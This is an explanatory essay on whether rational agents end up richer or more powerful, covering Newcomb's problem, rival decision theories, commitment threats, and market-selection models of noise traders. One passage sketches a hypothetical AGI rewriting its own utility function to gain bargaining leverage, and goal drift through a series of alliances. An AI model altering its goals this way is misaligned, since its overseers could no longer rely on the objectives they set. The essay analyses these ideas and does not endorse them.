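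In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a version for people, which they call resource rationality. A person is resource-rational if she uses the strategy that gives the best results her brain can achieve, after subtracting the cost of thinking. Suppose a shopper could save 50 pence by comparing every jar of jam, but the time is worth £2 to her. She is right to take the first decent jar she sees, even though she would have taken a different one if the shop had arranged its shelves differently. (We should measure the cost of thinking independently where we can, or we could excuse almost any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have cost too much.)

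A slightly inconsistent agent can beat a consistent one if it is faster. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* imagines one agent that takes 1 unit of time per step and never slips, and another that takes 0.99 units but slips on 1 per cent of its steps. If a single slip loses the race, the faster agent wins only when it makes none, which has a probability of 0.99^d over d steps. This probability stays above one half up to 68 steps, and in longer races the careful agent is the favourite. If the faster agent slipped only once in a thousand steps, it would remain the favourite up to 692 steps.

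The value of consistency depends on how long the task is, whether the agent can correct its lapses, and whether it faces rivals who look for inconsistencies, since they will find more than chance would expose. Developers train many AI systems without such rivals, so *Agency and Coherence* predicts weaker pressure on those systems to be consistent.

### What competent agents must know

Under certain assumptions, one part of rationality follows from competence. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They assumed only that the agent succeeds often enough, not that it obeys the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage, which they note current AI agents do not satisfy.

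The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, always sees which state it is in, and never chooses at random. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. The agent receives a goal with up to n stages, such as reaching one place, then doing something there, then reaching another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

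Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate, P̂, whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot has to push a door that opens with some unknown probability. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most 50 times in the next 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than 50 times. A competent robot will press the button that matches the more likely result. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 50. If the robot presses blue for numbers below 30 and red from 30 upwards, we can infer that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time, even if the robot has never stated that probability.

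The bound is tighter for agents that can handle longer goals. Suppose the door opens half the time and the agent's failure rate is 0.5. If n is 101, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, and if n is 10,001, it is within 1 point. So even an agent that fails often must know its environment well if it can handle very long goals. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that seriously violated the competence assumption.

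*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. This is because the robot could toss a coin to decide which button to press and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, while knowing nothing about the door.

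In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it continues to do well under a large enough set of changes in conditions. For a perfect agent, the model is exact. A causal model covers what would happen if something changed, as well as which things usually occur together. An insurer who knows only that car accidents rise with umbrella sales will predict accidents well until a shop's discount raises umbrella sales in a dry week.

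These results limit how ignorant a capable agent can be, but the limits are loose for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, n is 101 and δ is 0.5, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, which is six times the true probability. A very competent agent could therefore still badly misjudge the probability of an unlikely disaster. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that consider only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. A ruler whose power comes from an army and an office, and who can achieve few goals without them, may not meet the theorem's assumption about competence.

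The theorems cover one part of rationality, accurate beliefs about what one's actions will do. They don't cover another part, consistent preferences, because somebody else supplies the goals. The traveller in the taxi might know the odds of every traffic jam and be able to reach any city by the best available route. She would then do equally well if given the goal of reaching Berkeley, San Jose or San Francisco. She would have the accurate model that the theorem requires. But if her own preferences set her those three goals in turn, she would use that model to travel in a circle, paying for every ride.

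## Decision problems in which the rational agent ends up poorer

The traveller in the taxi loses money because her preferences are inconsistent. But some philosophers think there are also situations in which an agent with consistent preferences and accurate beliefs chooses rationally and predictably ends up poorer than someone who chooses irrationally. If they are right, success is not a reliable test of rationality, and an agent might gain power by being irrational.

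### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box. She may take both or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time forecast her choice. The opaque box now holds $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. She knows all of this.

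People who take one box find the million 99 times in 100, so they average $990,000. People who take both boxes usually get $1,000, but 1 time in 100 the predictor is wrong and they get $1,001,000. Their average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

Yet there is a simple argument for taking both. The predictor filled the boxes yesterday, and nothing she does now can change what is in them. If the opaque box is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only that one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only that one. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

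Both sides in this dispute want her to maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities she should use. In evidential decision theory, she weights each outcome by its probability given that she acts in a certain way. Taking one box is excellent evidence that it is full, so the option is worth $990,000 to her, against $11,000 for taking both. In causal decision theory, she considers only what her action could bring about. Since she can't affect the contents, she uses the same probability p that the opaque box is full for both options:

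one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't settle which choice is rational, because it takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given.

The puzzle arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (an evidentialist) takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

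Evidentialists do worse in another well-known case. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with similar sums. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get cancer. A woman values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1 million. If she is an evidentialist, she may refuse to smoke because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. But refusing can't remove the lesion, so she has given up $1,000 for nothing. A causalist smokes. (Some evidentialists reply that she already feels the craving, so whether she gives in to it tells her nothing more about the lesion.)

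### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) replied for the two-boxers that they never had any choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky to be offered better options, and each still gave up $1,000 by leaving the other box.

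Lewis did not expect this to convince the one-boxers, and called the dispute a standoff. He tried to imagine the reverse case, a predictor who rewards whatever evidentialists regard as irrational, but no such predictor is possible. If a predictor convincingly announces that he will leave the million for people he expects to take both boxes, then taking both is good evidence of a million, so evidentialists regard it as rational. Unlike causalists in Newcomb's problem, they can't knowingly face a predictor who rewards the choice they consider irrational, so they can consistently go on treating riches as a sign of rationality.

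The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in 2018 that the argument ends in deadlock. Suppose black-haired people get $1 million for pressing a button marked "black", blonde people get $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. Those who press "black" end up far richer, but a blonde person would be foolish to copy them. Bales holds that a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances differ only in their decisions and in what those decisions make a difference to. A causalist denies that her decision makes any difference to the opaque box, while an evidentialist thinks it does, in the sense that matters for choice. So anyone who uses the two averages to refute the causalist has already assumed that she is wrong.

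In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causalist suggest measuring success by how much wealth people create rather than how much they end up with. By this measure, two-boxers do better, since they add $1,000 to whatever the predictor left them.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Jones can press button O, which pays him $1,000, or button M, which normally does nothing. Black, a neurosurgeon, has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a certain pattern. The pattern always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to press M, but he sometimes presses O after it appears. When the chip detects the pattern, Black quickly reprograms the machine so that either button pays an additional $1 million. Pressing O is always worth $1,000 more, yet Jones gets the million whenever he presses M.

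Jones presses O and gets only $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, and that he could not have pressed M without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get it. The argument depends on a disputed claim from the free will debate, that a person loses an opportunity if someone else stands ready to block it, even if the blocker never has to act. A causalist can reject this claim, and Ahmed concludes only that she can't both accept it and keep Lewis's excuse.

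### A game with equal opportunities

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, agrees with Lewis about the original problem and tries to show that evidentialists do worse when everyone has the same opportunities. In Wells's example, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player must take the box, but can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000. Paying is silly because it doesn't change the contents.

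A predictor then predicts whether the player will pay for the box, and sets a light according to this table:

| | Predictor expects her to pay | Predictor expects her to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | A coin toss sets the light | Light on |
| Box contains the invoice | Light off | A coin toss sets the light |

The player can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

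Suppose an evidentialist looks, and treats the predictor as perfect. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and the cheque is the only possibility left in the table. She is then certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, she has a two in three chance of the cheque, worth about $2,667 on average, so she pays. If the light is off, she is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box free but loses about $3,667 on average by paying, so she pays in that case too.

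Before she looks at the light, she can work out that seeing it will lead her to pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average, whereas taking it free would gain her $1,000 on average. She would therefore rather spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, after which she takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average overall. A causalist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average. A generous predictor can't explain the causalist's success, because a coin toss determined what was in the box.

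The evidentialist would avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance, for instance by giving a proxy written orders to take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either, and still does well.

Ahmed defends evidential decision theory in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has described a problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists given the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can be read in four ways, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

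### Selling boxes to a causalist

A causalist who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 has still gained money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she would hand over her own money when she could have walked away.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the customer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Any box the customer buys therefore has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so a customer who buys one loses 25 cents on average.

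A causalist buys a box anyway. She reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one box contains money, since the seller can't have expected her to buy both. So by her own estimate, at least one box has at least a 50 per cent chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, and it costs $1. Once she has paid, she believes that the box she bought is probably empty.

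Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causalist foresees that she will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers, much as the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco for free.

The buyer might escape by tossing a coin to choose a box, if the seller can't predict the coin. But the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she sees a coin toss. A causalist would then decide not to toss, because tossing causes the boxes to be empty. The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and puts in $2.40 instead of $3, a causalist still values one of the boxes at $1.20 or more, though it is worth only 96 cents on average. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer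 mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Someone who can read a computer program's code may be able to predict the program's choices perfectly.

This is much harder for a causalist to excuse than Newcomb's problem. Nobody set money aside for people who choose differently, and she could have avoided any loss by buying neither box. But she can repair her theory without becoming a one-boxer. If she can't settle on one probability for each box, she might consider several and judge each purchase by the most pessimistic. She would then buy neither box. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets her an extra $1,000 whatever probabilities she uses.

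### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, propose functional decision theory for agents who want to avoid doing predictably worse than others. Under this theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure, much as a calculator's answer is the output of the rules of arithmetic. She asks which output would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere that someone runs the procedure or accurately models it.

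Suppose an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. She and her twin therefore both cooperate, and each gets $1 million.

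She takes one box in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason, since the predictor's model of her is a kind of twin. But she smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't model her decisions. She gets the larger sum in both problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no decision theory can do best in every problem. Always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet is a terrible rule, but its followers would prosper if a mind reader paid them for following it. They set such problems aside as unfair. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how she reaches her decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor will reward anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory, but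 they have not found an exact definition of fairness.

They apply functional decision theory to blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causalists and evidentialists pay once the program is running, because $1,000 is less than $1 million, so a good predictor blackmails them. An agent who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so a perfect predictor doesn't blackmail them. If the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against 9 refusers in 10,000, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. At error rates above 1 in 1,000, the same agent would pay.

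Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice not to pay "insane" for someone who already has the blackmail letter. He argues that if $1 would save you from ruin, and you were certain never to face anything like this again, you should pay, because never having been blackmailed is no longer one of your options.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the objection more vivid. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted you would take the right one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You can see the bomb, so she must have predicted you would take the right box. An agent who follows functional decision theory still takes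 the left box and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs", which requires someone who is certain of the outcome of each option to choose the best one.

Defenders reply that the example shows only one unlucky case. Someone whose policy is to take the left box saves $100 in almost every case, at a 1 in 10^24 risk of burning to death. The policy is worthwhile unless she would pay more than $10^26 to avoid that death. One commenter on MacAskill's draft compared her to a gambler who had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing a bet, lost it, and complained that the bet no longer looked so rational.

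A MIRI employee also objected to the principle itself. Suppose a good predictor offers you a coin toss that pays you $2 if you call it correctly and costs you $1 if you don't. He pays out only to people he predicts would pay up when they lose. After losing, you are certain that keeping your dollar is better, so if you follow the principle you keep it. The predictor foresees this and never pays you, even when you win, while people who would pay up gain 50 cents per toss on average.

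Both sides can accept all of these numbers. Someone choosing a policy before the predictor acts does best with the one that functional decision theory favours in these cases, and someone standing in front of the bomb does best by breaking it. Schwarz accordingly says that the theory's success depends on how we measure success. (He also doubts that it is well defined, because it requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to work out what would follow.)

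Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So if he follows the theory, he has children and lives a worse life than a causalist would. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, in which a defender of the theory answers its critics, dismisses this as an unfair problem. It is hard to say who is right without an exact definition of fairness.

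### Threats that work because they are irrational

People also lose by being predictably sensible when no near-perfect predictor is involved. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can work because carrying it out would be irrational.

Suppose a vineyard owner shares a stream with a neighbour who is thinking of diverting it. She threatens that if he does, she will blow up the dam, which would ruin them both.

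| What happens | Owner gets | Neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves the stream alone | 10 | 5 |
| He diverts it and she gives in | 4 | 8 |
| He diverts it and she blows up the dam | 0 | 0 |

If he knows that she calculates coolly, he won't believe her threat. Once he had diverted the stream, she would get 4 by giving in and 0 by blowing up the dam, so she would give in. He therefore diverts it, and she gets 4. If he knows that she is vengeful enough to blow up the dam anyway, he leaves the stream alone and she gets 10. Even if he is unsure, leaving it alone is the better choice for him when he puts the chance of revenge above 3 in 8.

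A rational owner can achieve the same result if she can visibly give up her freedom to back down, for example by wiring the dam to explode automatically when the water level falls. For the threat to work, the neighbour must believe that the owner's later interests won't stop her from carrying it out, but she doesn't have to be irrational.

Derek Parfit took the idea further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are on their way but won't arrive in time. The man thinks that even if he hands over the gold, the robber may kill him and his children so that nobody can identify the robber. He therefore takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it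 is agony and asks the robber to continue. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier disagrees that such acts are irrational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares count him among people who had ideas like theirs.

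Gauthier's own example is the "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. A "straightforward maximiser" cheats whenever she would gain by it. Suppose two people get 2 each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if neither does, and if only one keeps it, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. If everyone could tell which type the others were, constrained maximisers would get 2 from one another, while nobody would trust a straightforward maximiser, who would therefore get only 1.

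Real people can only partly read each other. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers, who cheat when they can. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time neither cooperates. When a constrained maximiser meets a cheat, the cheat fools her 20 per cent of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 and cheats 1.2. If cheats fooled her 30 per cent of the time, the averages would be 1.25 and 1.3, so cheats would do better. They would also do better at 20 per cent if only one person in ten were a constrained maximiser. People who keep agreements against their interest therefore do better than cheats only if they are good enough at recognising each other and common enough to meet often.

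### Changing one's goals to bargain better

An agent can also make a self-damaging threat believable by coming to want to carry it out. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given humans such desires. A person with enough pride would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay, so refusing is rational for him. Twins who care about each other will cooperate, even if both are causalists. Schwarz would build a successful agent for our world by giving a causalist some concern for others, without changing its decision theory.

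Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström consider how a machine might make such a change to itself in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Two agents have to divide $100, and get nothing if they can't agree. One alters its utility function so that receiving less than $80 would be dreadful for it, and makes sure the other can see this. The other's best response is to accept $20. But if both make the same alteration, neither can accept the other's terms and both get nothing.

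An agent has reason to alter itself like this only if it expects to do better by its old utility function. Usually that means it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe what it wants. Like the man in Parfit's story, it gives up something to influence an opponent. But it never has to become irrational, because altering itself serves its old utility function and rejecting $79 afterwards serves its new one.

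An agent can agree to a series of changes to its goals, each sensible at the time, and end up working against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and each adopts the other's goal alongside its own. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will go to war unless they adopt its tastes. The offer may be worth accepting by their new shared standard, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. If they accept, the former paperclip maximiser will want to rid the universe of paperclips. It could prevent this by making its first change on the condition that no later change would leave it worse off by its original goal.

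Power reduces an agent's need for irrational threats, because they are most useful when rivals can hurt it. As Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström note, an agent far stronger than everyone around it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. A vineyard owner who could stop her neighbour from reaching the stream would gain nothing from a reputation for revenge.

### How often irrationality would pay

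The vineyard owner is a coherent example of an agent who benefits from an irrational disposition, and one such example is enough to show that this is possible. Her vengefulness works against her interests if anyone ever tests it, yet she does better than a calculating owner would. So we can't infer from an agent's success that all its dispositions are rational, or from one irrational disposition that it will fail. Followers of Gauthier would call her rational, but that wouldn't change how well she does.

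Examples like these can't show how often irrationality makes an agent richer, because whoever invents them chooses the predictors and the payoffs. It is just as easy to invent a predictor who leaves a million for people who take both boxes. People hardly ever meet a predictor like Newcomb's, and Schwarz gives this as a reason not to worry about losing to her. Jack Spencer also calls the familiar version "fantastical" in a review of *Classical Philosophical Arguments: Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection that Ahmed edited. However, he thinks that monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas might produce realistic versions. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that cases like the two boxes for $1 may be rare now but could become common, because a seller who could predict causalists would profit from arranging them.

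To find out whether being vengeful makes an owner richer, we would have to measure how many neighbours ignore threats and whether they can tell which owners would carry them out. Suppose every neighbour could see whether an owner was vengeful, but some were reckless enough to divert the stream anyway. The vengeful owner would get 10 from each cautious neighbour and 0 from each reckless one, while a calculating owner would get 4 from everybody. The vengeful owner would do better as long as fewer than 60 per cent of neighbours were reckless. But if neighbours couldn't tell the two owners apart, the calculating one would frighten off just as many of them and still get 4 from each of the rest, so the vengeful owner would never do better.

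## Whether irrational agents survive in models of markets and evolution

How well the vineyard owner does depends on which neighbours she happens to have. But over many disputes, some kinds of owner would grow rich and buy more land while others went bankrupt. Economists and biologists model this process with agents who gain wealth or leave more descendants when they do well, so their behaviour becomes more common. Wealth is a form of power because it lets an agent bring about more outcomes. Descendants give power more to a lineage than to an individual, since a larger lineage can hold more territory and food. We can count both wealth and descendants, so we can use these models to find out whether rational agents end up with more of them.

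### Acting as if they maximised

Critics of economics once complained that textbooks assumed managers maximised profits, when managers had neither the information nor the tools to do so. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that managers didn't need either. A firm whose habits bring high returns will expand, whatever the reason for those habits, and a firm with worse habits will shrink unless outsiders keep putting money into it. After enough competition, the surviving firms behave as if they had maximised their returns. Other economists applied the argument to investors, reasoning that those with worse forecasts should lose their money to those with better ones. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace this history and call the idea the market selection hypothesis.

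The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that anyone who believes in profit maximisation because of natural selection should model the selection, since it may lead to maximisation only in certain circumstances. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modelled it in 1999. In their model a firm has an uncertain income, and its owners want the largest total of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. The best policy for the owners pays out cash that the firm would need in a long run of bad luck, so the firm almost surely fails eventually. A firm that hoards cash serves its owners less well but may last for ever. If new firms try enough different policies, nearly all the old firms will be ones that did not maximise.

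### Two bettors and a coin

Suppose two people bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In each round they can buy tickets that pay £1 on heads and tickets that pay £1 on tails, and both people face the same prices. Each spends all their wealth on tickets, divided according to their beliefs. One correctly believes the chance of heads is 0.6, so she spends 60 per cent on heads. The other thinks the coin is fair and spends half on each.

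Whatever the prices are, her wealth relative to his rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the coin lands heads, and falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it lands tails. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020 per round.

If they start with the same amount and get 60 heads in 100 rounds, she ends up with about 7.5 times as much as he has. The chance that luck puts him ahead is about 18 per cent after 100 rounds and below 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 rounds.

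Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general rule for bettors who always divide their wealth in the same way. It uses a measure of how far a bettor's division is from the truth, called relative entropy:

I = Σ q(s) × ln(q(s) / α(s)), summed over every outcome s.

Here q(s) is the true probability of an outcome and α(s) is the share of wealth that the bettor stakes on it. The relative entropy is 0 for the accurate bettor and about 0.020 for her rival, who thinks the coin is fair, and the difference is the rate at which she pulls ahead. Someone who thought the chance of heads was 0.75 would have a relative entropy of about 0.054, so he would lose to both of them. Anyone who keeps staking nothing on an outcome that can happen will eventually lose everything.

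As money moves between our two bettors, the price of a heads ticket approaches the true probability, although neither of them has learned anything. In a similar example in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), the price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. By this rule, a heads ticket costs 55p at first and about 59p once she has 7.5 times his wealth.

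This is the favourable case for Friedman. But the accurate bettor did well partly because she divided her money. Suppose another bettor has the same correct belief and wants to maximise her expected wealth. If someone offers her even odds, each pound she stakes on heads returns £1.20 on average, so she stakes everything on heads in every round. After ten rounds her expected wealth is more than six times what she started with. But she loses everything unless the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If it does, she has 1,024 times what she started with.

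Her beliefs are correct and her preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, yet she is almost certain to be ruined. She should have staked 20 per cent of her wealth each time to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. This follows from a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, someone who follows this rule with correct beliefs will eventually own nearly everything. Rational investors who maximise something else can lose to people whose investment rules don't follow from any consistent preferences.

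### When accurate beliefs are enough

Later models let people choose how much to save as well as how to invest. Alvaro Sandroni found in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only those whose forecasts are or become correct survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to economies with complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that matters to them. The result also requires that total resources stay within fixed limits and that every trader be unwilling to risk having nothing to consume, which rules out the woman who stakes everything.

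Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect who survives. Each trader sells consumption in futures she thinks unlikely and buys more in futures she thinks likely. Over time, the probability the inaccurate trader gave to the actual course of events shrinks relative to the probability the accurate trader gave it. The inaccurate trader has therefore already sold most of what she could have consumed in that future.

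Patience does matter. When events are independent, like coin tosses, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(β) − I

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and I is the relative entropy of her beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the market's highest vanishes. Suppose the accurate bettor has a discount factor of 0.96 and her rival, who thinks the coin is fair, has one of 0.99. Her index is about −0.041 and his about −0.030, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth. She hasn't made a mistake. Selection by wealth can remove her only because she wanted to spend her money early, not to be rich in the distant future.

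In incomplete markets, where people can't bet on everything, traders with correct beliefs may end up with almost none of the wealth, even if they are as patient as everyone else. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors can buy only one asset, which always doubles their money. One knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. Given his tastes, the optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the realist has no way to bet against him. They start with equal shares of their joint wealth, and ten periods later the realist has 1.7 per cent of it. Blume and Easley (2002) point out, in a draft of *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, that with different tastes a pessimist might be the one who saves too much. Coury found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth, however patient the traders are.

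Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can insure against every change in their wages or health. So Sandroni's result describes a limiting case, and it is hard to know how close a given market comes to it.

### Noise traders

Noise traders are investors who act on worthless information as if it were useful. Friedman thought they would buy high, sell low and disappear. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which noise traders can earn more on average than rational investors.

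The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend. One always costs 1, while the price of the other depends on demand. People invest when young and must sell when old. Noise traders misjudge the second asset's future price by a random amount, and rational investors know this. When noise traders have pushed the price too low, a rational investor would like to buy, but noise traders may be even more pessimistic when she has to sell. So she buys less than she otherwise would. The noise traders' unpredictability makes the asset risky even though its dividend is certain.

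A noise trader's average return exceeds a rational investor's, given equal starting wealth, by

ρ − A × (ρ² + σ²).

Here ρ is the average amount by which noise traders overestimate the price, and σ measures how much their opinions vary. A is a positive number that falls as investors become more averse to risk and as noise traders become more common. Optimists gain because they hold more of the risky asset and so earn more of the reward for bearing its risk. They lose because their demand raises the price, and because they buy most when other noise traders are buying too. As a result, noise traders earn more than rational investors only when they are moderately optimistic. If A is 2 and σ is 0.2, they earn less than rational investors when ρ is 0.05, more when it is 0.25, and less when it is 0.5.

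An agent can earn a higher average return and still be ruined, like the woman who staked everything on heads. De Long and colleagues warn that noise traders might be "poor virtually for certain" even with high expected wealth. They also let new investors copy whichever strategy has recently done better. Noise traders can then take over once they are common enough if the newcomers compare only returns, but they always decline if the newcomers also allow for risk.

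In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) modelled the long-run wealth of noise traders who misjudge the risk of assets and do not affect prices. The probability that these traders end up with a high share of all wealth can be close to 1.

The coin at even odds shows how such an error might help. Suppose two bettors are equally cautious, and more cautious than Kelly's rule requires. (In economists' terms, both have a relative risk aversion of 3, where Kelly's rule corresponds to 1.) One correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.6, and she stakes about 7 per cent of her wealth each round. The other thinks it is 0.75 and stakes about 18 per cent, which is closer to Kelly's 20 per cent. The logarithm of his wealth grows by about 0.020 a round and hers by about 0.011, so after 100 rounds with 60 heads he has 2.4 times as much as she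 does. If he thought the chance was 0.95, he would stake 45 per cent and his wealth would shrink. His mistake helps him only because it offsets his caution, which he would defend as reasonable.

De Long and colleagues also argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each individual was likely to fade, because a lucky few would do extremely well. Blume and Easley reject this in their survey because it relies on there being infinitely many traders, so that some lucky ones always remain. Any real group eventually runs out of them. If a million people each repeatedly bet everything they have on their own coin, at even odds and with a 60% chance of winning each toss, about 6,000 of them are left after ten rounds, with more than six times the group's original wealth between them. After 40 rounds, there is only about a 1 in 750 chance that even one of them has any money.

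### Influence without survival

The 1991 model assumed that noise traders don't affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) dropped this assumption. In its model, two traders each start with half of a stock that pays out once, on a distant date, and they trade with each other until then. One knows the average growth rate of the eventual payout, and the other's estimate of it is always wrong by the same amount.

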